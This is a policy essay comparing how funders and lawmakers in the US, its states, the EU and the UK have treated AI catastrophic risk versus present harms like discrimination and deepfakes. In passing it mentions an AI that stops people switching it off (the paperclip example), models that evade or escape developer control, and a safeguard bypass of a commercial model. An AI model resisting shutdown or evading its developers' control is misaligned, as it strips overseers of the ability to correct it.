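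Another large sum goes to neither concern. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Gates Foundation, the Ballmer Group and others plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. Campaigners against algorithmic discrimination have often objected to software in these settings. A foundation that cares about poverty and has some money for AI may be choosing between restraining such tools and building them. If so, campaigns against present harm compete for its money more with projects to build helpful AI than with work to prevent extinction.

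### Scarce people and new fortunes

Donors who fund only one of the two fields can still affect the other through salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger budgets so that they can compete for top talent, and says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A laboratory with $70 million to spend over two years can easily outbid an institute with a $500,000 grant when both want to hire the same machine-learning graduate. Groups that need lawyers, sociologists or community organisers would be less affected, because few safety laboratories hire them. If the two concerns do compete for resources, they may now compete more for technical staff than for money.

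The donors may also not stay separate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports an estimate by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI have listed their shares. Chen notes that Anthropic has since listed. The estimate comes from an organisation that hopes to advise many of the new donors, and it depends on share prices. One person Chen consulted saw at least a 10% chance that the leading AI companies would crash in value within two years.

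A crash would hurt work on AI catastrophe first, because much of its funding comes from people who own shares in AI companies. Another problem, Stan points out, is that independent scrutiny of these companies now depends on their success. Groups that study present harm rely more on endowments like the Ford Foundation's $16 billion. A general fall in the stock market would shrink those too, though probably by less.

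If the money arrives, even a small part could transform either campaign. One per cent of $40 billion is $400 million, four times what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year. Some donors with AI fortunes already look beyond catastrophe. According to Observer, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave $14 million towards a $60 million study of giving people with low incomes $1,000 a month, because he wanted to know how ordinary people would fare if AI transformed the economy. But many of the new donors will have worked with people who fear extinction, and few will have met anyone like Robert Dillon. Some present-harm groups may also refuse money from the industry they criticise. Most of these donors, unlike Ford or Moskovitz, have yet to choose their causes, so a dollar given to one concern could have gone to the other.

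## Have lawmakers traded one agenda for the other?

Silva and Oduro argue from the growth of AI safety that the movement's money and influence have turned governments away from harm the public already suffers and towards existential threats. But their data are research papers, which can't show what legislators did. If lawmakers had traded one agenda for the other, rules on present harm should have weakened at about the time rules on catastrophic risk arrived, and officials should sometimes have cited the new rules as a reason for the weakening.

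Since January 2025, governments on both sides of the Atlantic have dropped, narrowed or postponed rules against algorithmic discrimination, while keeping several rules for frontier models and adding new ones. But the order of events and the reasons officials gave rarely fit the claim that lawmakers traded one set of rules for the other.

### Washington drops both and brings back one

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both concerns. Its purpose clause, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation in the same sentence as risks to national security. The order required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report their safety tests to the government. It also told federal agencies to tackle algorithmic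 discrimination in housing, public benefits and criminal justice.

President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025. Three months later he told agencies to stop enforcing rules on disparate impact wherever they could. Under those rules, a practice that hurts one group much more than another can be illegal even if nobody meant it to. Complaints about software that discriminates by accident, as the American health care algorithm did, often depend on this idea.

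The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closest to a trade within a single document. In it, the administration told the federal standards agency to delete references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to AI risks, and called for testing frontier models for dangers to national security. But the plan didn't present the deletion as a way to make room for the testing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* describes the plan's aim as American technological dominance through deregulation, infrastructure and influence over the ideology of AI systems. The administration treated work against discrimination as a form of bias. CIO Dive reported that an order signed the same day stopped the government from buying AI that, in Trump's words, "has been infused with partisan bias".

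Some protections survived. Federal agencies must still test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, although the guidance now contains much less about unequal treatment. In May 2025 Trump also signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

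Federal oversight of frontier models returned in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the executive order of 2 June as a measure for cybersecurity and American leadership. Officials are to develop secret tests of how well models can hack, and companies may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out any compulsory licence. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the scheme with the safety review requirement Trump revoked 17 months earlier. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Trump put off signing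 a broader version that was ready on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other people in the technology industry.

The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a partner company found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the flaw's severity but complied, and both models went offline worldwide (NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

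By the summer of 2026 the federal government had rebuilt some of its oversight of frontier models but none of Biden's programme on discrimination. The new oversight can't have caused the programme's end, because the programme ended 17 months before that oversight began, at the same time as Biden's safety reporting. The new measures may still keep officials too busy to revive the programme.

### Three states add rules and Colorado retreats

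California's lawmakers have handled both concerns in the same sessions. SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI catastrophe, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and build in a way to shut the models down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits over some of the worst outcomes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, the same month he signed bills on sexual and electoral deepfakes, labels for AI-generated content, and health insurers' use of AI.

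A year later Newsom's choices were almost the reverse. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law on catastrophic risk that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. Someone looking only at those two decisions could conclude that California had swapped one agenda for the other.

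Other decisions that autumn are evidence against such a trade. Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that includes special protections for children. State agencies also adopted rules on automated decisions and on discrimination by hiring software. Newsom gave the privacy agency's new rules as one reason for vetoing SB 7, and the burden the bill would place on businesses using even harmless tools as the other.

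The best candidate for crowding out in California is AB 2930, which would have required checks for discrimination in software that makes important decisions about people. The legislature considered it in 2024 alongside SB 1047, and its author shelved it at the end of the session after amendments had narrowed it to employment. SB 1047 got most of the publicity that summer, and AB 2930 might have done better without it. But AB 2930 also threatened to bind a very wide range of businesses, and their opposition is enough to explain its failure.

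New York added rules on both concerns. In December 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that makes state agencies disclose and supervise their automated decision-making. The state then required companion chatbots to respond to signs that a user is suicidal. In December 2025 Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Before signing, she negotiated much lower fines and brought the text closer to California's. Illinois also has a frontier law, and since January 2026 the state has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

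People lost the most protection in Colorado. In May 2024 the state passed the country's first comprehensive AI law, which focused on discrimination. Companies that made or used "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubts early on, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act*, and businesses objected that the law was unworkable. The law's start date slipped from February to June 2026.

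Colorado then replaced the law within five weeks. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and on 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the suit, the first time the federal government had intervened against a state AI law. According to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026), the department argued that a company that must prevent unequal outcomes has to take race and sex into account, which violates the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Attorney General Pam Bondi accused states like Colorado of forcing companies to advance "a radical, far left worldview". A judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. Both chambers then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 and 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

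Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report to the attorney general (the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). From 1 January 2027 a company must tell people that it is using decision-making software, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the case. The company no longer has to check whether its software rejects one group more than another. The remaining duties may go unenforced for a while because a court order temporarily stops the attorney general from bringing cases. The new definition of the technology doesn't mention AI, so that nobody can call the statute an AI law (Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*).

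Colorado got no law on frontier models in exchange. The company that sued, the federal lawyers and the businesses that complained all objected to the discrimination law's requirements, and none of their reported reasons involved catastrophe. A state can therefore lose its protections against present harm even when nobody has prioritized extinction risk.

### Europe postpones the rules for hiring and policing

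The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for the two concerns. One set covers high-risk uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides on credit or identifies people by their faces. The other set covers general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test for severe dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

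The Commission proposed the high-risk rules in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators kept those rules and added others for general-purpose models during the negotiations, so at that stage Europe had not traded one agenda for the other. Developers' duties on systemic risk began in August 2025, while most high-risk duties were to start a year later.

They did not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for general-purpose models kept their dates, and the Commission's AI Office gained new powers to investigate and fine companies. The postponed rules cover police programs that search for a suspect's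 face after a crime, like the one that picked out Robert Dillon.

The regulation attributes the delay to practical problems, since technical standards were late and many national authorities did not yet exist. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen denies that the delay means backing down, though the report also mentions lobbying by American and European technology firms and pressure from Washington. The Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* refers more openly to the goal of a "more competitive European Union". It places the change in a series of ten packages that also loosen rules on farming, chemicals, defence and the environment, which worry about rogue AI can't explain.

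The Commission's work on catastrophic risk from frontier models probably did little to delay the high-risk standards by taking up officials' time. The standards come mainly from separate European standards bodies, where committees of outside experts draft them. They were already behind schedule in July 2025, when the Commission had a code of practice for general-purpose models ready. If the same people had been responsible for both, work on the code might have delayed the standards.

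The regulation also added protections against present harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to sell AI systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or systems that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies also have more freedom to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their software.

Lawmakers in Brussels struck a bargain, but both sides of it concerned present harm. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, after a scandal over sexual images from Musk's chatbot Grok (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, called the ban on such images "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). Members who wanted the ban got it in a law that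 also made job applicants wait another 16 months for protection from biased software.

### Britain takes bias off an institute's list

Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 gave more of its timetable to catastrophic risks than to present harms, but its declaration named bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm. In a speech in London that week, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, argued against ranking one concern above the other. She said that someone who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm faces a threat that is existential for them. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to study harm to society, including bias, alongside dangerous capabilities.

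In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is probably the most explicit case of a government removing discrimination from an institution's remit while keeping severe risk.

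The practical loss was fairly small, because the institute had never been a regulator and the bodies that enforce data protection and equality law kept their powers over biased software. Campaigners focused on catastrophe did not clearly gain either. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but no bill to introduce them had reached Parliament when Kyle announced the new name.

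The timing suggests that Britain was adjusting to Washington's position. A few days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by then the word seems to have been a liability for both camps.

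Parliament both weakened and strengthened protections against present harm that year. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for organisations to let software take decisions about people without human involvement. It also made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent.

### Why discrimination lost and deepfakes won

Grouping all present harm together hides how differently lawmakers have treated its parts.

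| Jurisdiction | Algorithmic discrimination | Sexual deepfakes and chatbots | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Programme revoked, 2025 | Deepfake law, 2025 | Reporting revoked, 2025; voluntary review, 2026 |
| California | Broad bill failed, 2024; agency rules, 2025 | New laws, 2024 and 2025 | Bill vetoed, 2024; milder law, 2025 |
| New York | Rules for state agencies, 2024 | Chatbot law, 2025 | Law signed, 2025 |
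| Colorado | Law replaced by a weaker one, 2026 | Deepfake law, 2025 | No frontier law |
| European Union | Duties postponed, 2026 | Ban, 2026 | Duties kept |
| United Kingdom | Bias dropped from institute's remit, 2025 | Deepfake offence, 2025 | Institute kept |

Rules on deepfakes and chatbots advanced in every place in the table, while rules on discrimination fared worse. If warnings of catastrophe had used up lawmakers' attention, rules on all three should have fared badly, so any explanation has to account for what was different about discrimination.

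Hostility to diversity policy explains much of the retreat from rules on algorithmic harm in the United States. Trump's order on disparate impact also covers lending and housing decisions made without AI, so fear of AI catastrophe can't be the reason for it. Bondi's objection to Colorado's law was ideological. But hostility to diversity policy explains little of the retreat in Europe, where the law that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems also describes detecting bias as a substantial public interest.

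A change of government explains why Biden's order ended on the day it did, though it explains less about Colorado and Britain. Democrats ran Colorado both when it passed its law and when it replaced it. The British institute dropped bias under Labour, although the Conservatives had included bias in its remit when they founded it. But both governments were dealing with a new administration in Washington that disliked such rules.

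Competition with China is a common argument for deregulating AI, and Trump's action plan relies on it. But that argument should have weakened the rules on frontier models most, since the two countries are racing to build those models. Hiring software used in Denver has little to do with the race. Rivalry with China can even justify tighter control of frontier models, because a model that helps hackers is a security problem. Critics of the June export controls complained that taking Anthropic's models offline gave Chinese developers time to catch up, but the Commerce Department imposed the controls anyway.

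Industry lobbying has worked against both kinds of rule. Technology executives helped to shrink the June order on frontier models as well as Colorado's law. The rules may have fared differently because they affect different numbers of companies. Frontier laws bind perhaps a dozen large developers, some of which support them. A law on discrimination binds every bank, hospital, landlord and employer that uses software to choose between people, including small firms that can say the paperwork would ruin them. Deepfake bans are different again, because few respectable businesses want to defend apps that make fake nude images of strangers. This explanation fits Europe and the American states, and it does not depend on anyone having warned of extinction.

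The White House's opposition to a Utah bill is further evidence that lawmakers have not simply traded one agenda for the other. In February 2026, the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). An administration that wanted rules on catastrophe instead of rules on discrimination would have had no reason to oppose it. HB 286 would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots, so its defeat was a loss for both camps.

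Lawmakers who have acted on frontier models could still feel that they have dealt with AI, which would be a subtler kind of displacement. The frontier laws give some reason to worry about this. California and New York rely on safety plans that the companies write themselves. Silva and Oduro report that most such plans deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set no level of discrimination at which a company must act. They name two exceptions: the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere, whose plan covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. A legislator could believe that a law requiring "AI safety frameworks" protects people from biased software, even though most of the frameworks barely mention bias.

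No study seems to have followed both agendas through hearings, bills and enacted laws over several years. A good one would record how much committee time each concern received, and whether discrimination bills failed more often in sessions when a frontier AI bill was advancing. It would have plenty of material, since an economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

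### What a national law would cost

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so it could still trade one agenda for the other. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban would have blocked state rules on both concerns without replacing them. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and ordered some federal broadband money withheld from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

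The executive branch's campaign mainly threatens rules on present harm. Trump's order singled out Colorado's law on discrimination. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do that (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

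The bills in Congress could override different laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists its four parts as frontier governance, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. None is devoted to discrimination or surveillance. For three years the draft would override state laws on how developers build AI models, but not state laws on how people use them or general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

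The national law would mainly override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. It would also override two California measures that matter for present harm, the law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and parts of the law on watermarks (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The catastrophe camp would get a national law in exchange for state laws that are mostly its own.

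Campaigners against present harms still have reason to worry. Colorado's original law put duties on companies that made high-risk software as well as on those that used it, and a court might treat the duties on makers as regulation of development. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state laws in court. The protection offered by the exceptions would depend on how broadly judges read the word "developer".

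The draft bill that Anthropic circulated, and Politico published on 16 October 2026, makes a similar bargain on better terms for the companies. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Mother Jones objects in *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) that these conditions leave out harm such as AI-powered fraud.

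In exchange, the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*). Most of those rules concern catastrophic risk, but the bill would also forbid every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model's development or use. If a frontier model turned out to discriminate against borrowers, a consumer protection agency might be unable to take it off the market. Commerce couldn't either, because discrimination isn't one of the three listed dangers. This is the clearest way a law about catastrophe could directly weaken protection from present harm.

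Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, says the bill overrides state law because some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. He says the draft lets states protect children and whistleblowers and keep their ordinary liability law, and he promises clearer wording on what else they may do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears catastrophe, had written in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill would give up important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He quotes Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and still thinks the bill gives up too much. Anyone who wants strong state laws, whether against catastrophe or present harm, has a reason to oppose it.

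States may now have to give up less in exchange for a national law on catastrophic risk. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its first version would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan announced a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states would give up very little if it passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the start of December and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

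Committee time is harder to create. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so it was split into 11 bills. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which also writes consumer protection law. If that committee spends a day on audits of frontier models, it can't use that day for a bill about data brokers or biased credit scores.

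Events have also led lawmakers to give frontier bills higher priority. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, members of Congress had introduced bills to test frontier models before release and to require a way to shut them down (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The arrests that followed false face matches have not led to a comparable rush of bills.

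The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a better test than anything so far. Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies' safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, and many supported rules on discrimination before Trump returned to office. If they revive those rules while warnings of catastrophe are still prominent, the change of government in 2025 will look like the main reason the rules disappeared. If they pass a law on frontier AI but no rules on discrimination, the case that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about discrimination will be much stronger than it is now.

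## Do measures against one kind of harm also reduce the other?

A legislature with time for only one AI bill could still protect people from both kinds of harm if the same measure worked against both. People who want the two camps to cooperate often argue that it would, because present harm makes a catastrophe more likely, both come from the same failings in the industry, and the same rules would restrain both. If so, each campaign's successes partly help the other, even when the two compete for headlines. Some of these claims have much better support than others, and some remedies for one kind of harm could make the other worse.

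### How present harm could lead to catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how existing AI systems could contribute to an existential catastrophe. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push the countries involved to develop or use nuclear or biological weapons.

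Several of the pathways involve rivalry between states. If governments treat AI as an arms race, each has a reason to skip safety work, so someone is more likely to build a powerful system that nobody can control. The rivalry could also lead to war, and even if it doesn't, it takes money and attention away from other dangers. AI that helps hackers makes all of this worse by giving governments more to fear from each other.

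Other pathways involve people's beliefs. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that keep users looking, often by making them angry. This increases polarisation and spreads falsehoods. A misinformed public is less likely to accept quarantine or vaccines in a pandemic, and a polarised parliament finds it harder to pass laws on any large danger, including climate change.

Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power forever, which counts as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. Private companies add to the danger by selling surveillance tools. Amazon's doorbell camera business, for example, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments. Large technology companies can also resist governments that try to regulate them. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site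 until the two sides reached an agreement.

Two further pathways are more direct. Someone could use AI to design a dangerous pathogen, and training large models adds to climate change. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing.

The first steps in these pathways are mostly well documented. Police use face recognition, and falsehoods about vaccines spread during COVID-19. The last steps, from a misinformed public or a surveillance state to the end of civilisation, are arguments about what could happen. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their work a position paper and don't estimate the probability of any pathway.

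The estimated benefit of reducing misinformation depends heavily on the missing probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that could end civilisation, and that the response to it would fail one time in ten. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If misinformation raises the failure rate from 10% to 12%, the risk becomes 0.12%, and a law that removed half of this effect would lower it by 0.01 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the law saves 800,000 lives in expectation. But if misinformation raises the failure rate only to 10.02%, the same law saves 8,000. Misinformation weakens the pandemic response in both cases, and nobody knows which failure rate is closer to the truth.

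Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank rivalry between states as the top research priority because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. Surveillance seems less worrying to them because it affects only one. They stress that this ranking is highly uncertain. Counting sources is also a crude method, since a strong effect on one source could matter more than weak effects on five.

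If the ranking is right, however, it weakens the case that the two campaigns reinforce each other. Many campaigns on present harm work on surveillance, but few work on rivalry between states, and biased hiring and lending aren't among the pathways. The choice of remedy also matters. Banning police face recognition would make a permanent police state a little less likely. Making the software more accurate might have spared Robert Dillon his arrest, but it could make such a state more likely.

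### Decisive and accumulative risk

In most of these pathways, present harm makes some other disaster more likely. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) suggests that many present harms could together become the disaster. The usual story about AI and extinction is what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one sudden, enormous event. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources and stops people from switching it off, because both help it make more paperclips.

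In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions build up and interact over years, weakening society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This doesn't require superintelligence. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where no single emission does much damage but the total may do irreversible harm.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other riot instead of cooperating. Countries busy with their own crises can't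 organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one place can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is a good example of how shocks spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence for an unrecoverable collapse.

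Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it is realistic and gives regulators a reason to watch for early warning signs. But regulators would need to know what level of disruption is dangerous. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still lack good methods for finding out, and calls for computer simulations. The account of accumulative risk is coherent, but it does not yet include an estimate of how likely that risk is.

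The scenario also depends on a trigger that people concerned about catastrophe already worry about, an attack that blacks out three continents. Such an attack would be a catastrophe by most definitions, even in a healthy society. In the scenario, the earlier harms keep society from recovering. The two agendas therefore look like complements, since preventing the attack and strengthening society each help, but that doesn't make work on present harm a replacement for work on catastrophe.

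Someone who cares only about extinction therefore has some reason to support campaigns against disinformation and mass surveillance. They have much less reason to support a campaign for one person in Dillon's position, because a single false arrest does little to weaken civilisation. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. Campaigners who think a false arrest is bad enough in itself may not want to justify their work by its effect on the risk of collapse.

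### Shared causes

Some people who favour a joint campaign argue that a few AI companies make decisions that affect everyone, with almost no oversight, and that this is dangerous whether their products are unreliable text generators or the beginnings of superintelligence. Even an unreliable system could do terrible damage, for example if a military connected it to nuclear weapons. The argument is attractive because the two camps could act together without first settling their main disagreement, about how powerful AI will become.

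There is some expert support for the idea that measures against one kind of harm also reduce the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a structured survey that seeks agreement among experts) with 272 participants. They ranked the centralisation of power and false information among the most important risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. They thought users and the public would bear the harm, while responsibility lay mainly with frontier developers and those who govern AI.

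The experts also gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, but the survey counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is far from extinction. The survey shows that many experts put both kinds of concern on one list. Because it records opinion, it can't show that the risks have a common cause.

The study's explanation in terms of costs is more convincing than one based on the companies' motives. A company that releases a product too early keeps the profit, while other people bear most of the damage. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $10 million in lost sales and prevent $50 million of harm, of which the developer would have to pay only $5 million. The developer would be $5 million better off skipping the test. Whether the harm is a thousand unfair rejections or a break-in at a hospital, a rule that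 made the company pay for all of it would change the decision.

The explanation fits chatbots better than police software. Competition between AI companies did not lead the police to arrest Dillon. Weak accountability was probably to blame there too, but stricter oversight of OpenAI would not have made the police more accountable.

So far the case for shared causes rests on argument and examples. Comparing many products would provide better evidence, by showing whether the ones companies rushed out led to both more discrimination and more dangerous failures.

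### One rule for both

The same legal tool can cover both kinds of harm, and incident reporting in the European Union is probably the best example. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a recruitment system that excludes people because of their ethnicity or gender as an example of such a breach. The harm can count even if a person makes the final choice, as long as the employer considers only applicants who passed the software's first check.

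The draft would require a report about a breach of fundamental rights only if the breach interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. A face recognition system that often misidentifies people from some ethnic groups would qualify, but one false match like Dillon's probably would not.

Developers of frontier models report serious incidents under a separate procedure with similar categories. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, and 15 days for an infringement of fundamental rights. Developers can therefore use the same form to report an AI agent that has escaped their control or a chatbot that discriminates.

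This shows that lawmakers can write one measure to cover both concerns, but not that the measure reduces either kind of harm. There is little experience to judge by, because the duties for hiring software have been postponed until December 2027.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is much narrower. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It defines catastrophic risk much as Anthropic's draft bill does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. Its short list of causes is also similar, but it adds serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

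Suppose a program that ranks job applicants has learned from an employer's past decisions to mark women down. If training it took 10²⁰ operations, it would need a million times more to reach California's threshold. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the safety plans the law requires cover only catastrophic risk, which it defines in a way that excludes unfair rejections, however many there are. Even if the program runs on a frontier model above the threshold, the model's developer doesn't have to test it for bias. The developer must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, which might warn an employer against using it for hiring.

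The table compares how five tools would apply to this program and to a frontier model that could help someone attack a power grid.

| Tool | Biased hiring system | Dangerous frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan required above a compute threshold | No: it takes far too little computing to train, and the plan covers only catastrophe | Yes, if training took enough computing |
| Incident reporting | Yes under the EU's definition, if the bias is on a large scale; no under SB 53 | Yes under both, though SB 53 covers few near misses |
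| Independent audit | Yes, if the auditor can see results for each group of applicants | Yes, if the auditor can test the model and its safeguards |
| Liability | Yes, but applicants seldom learn why they lost | Partly: a company can't pay for more damage than it can afford |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees who report a breach of the law | Yes, and SB 53 also protects some warnings about lawful activity |

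Four of the five tools can cover both systems, but only if lawmakers write them that way. Under a law that just requires "audits", one auditor may look for sex discrimination while another tests whether a model can hack into a power company, and neither could do the other's job. But the same rules could determine who may call themselves an auditor, what companies must show them, and who pays.

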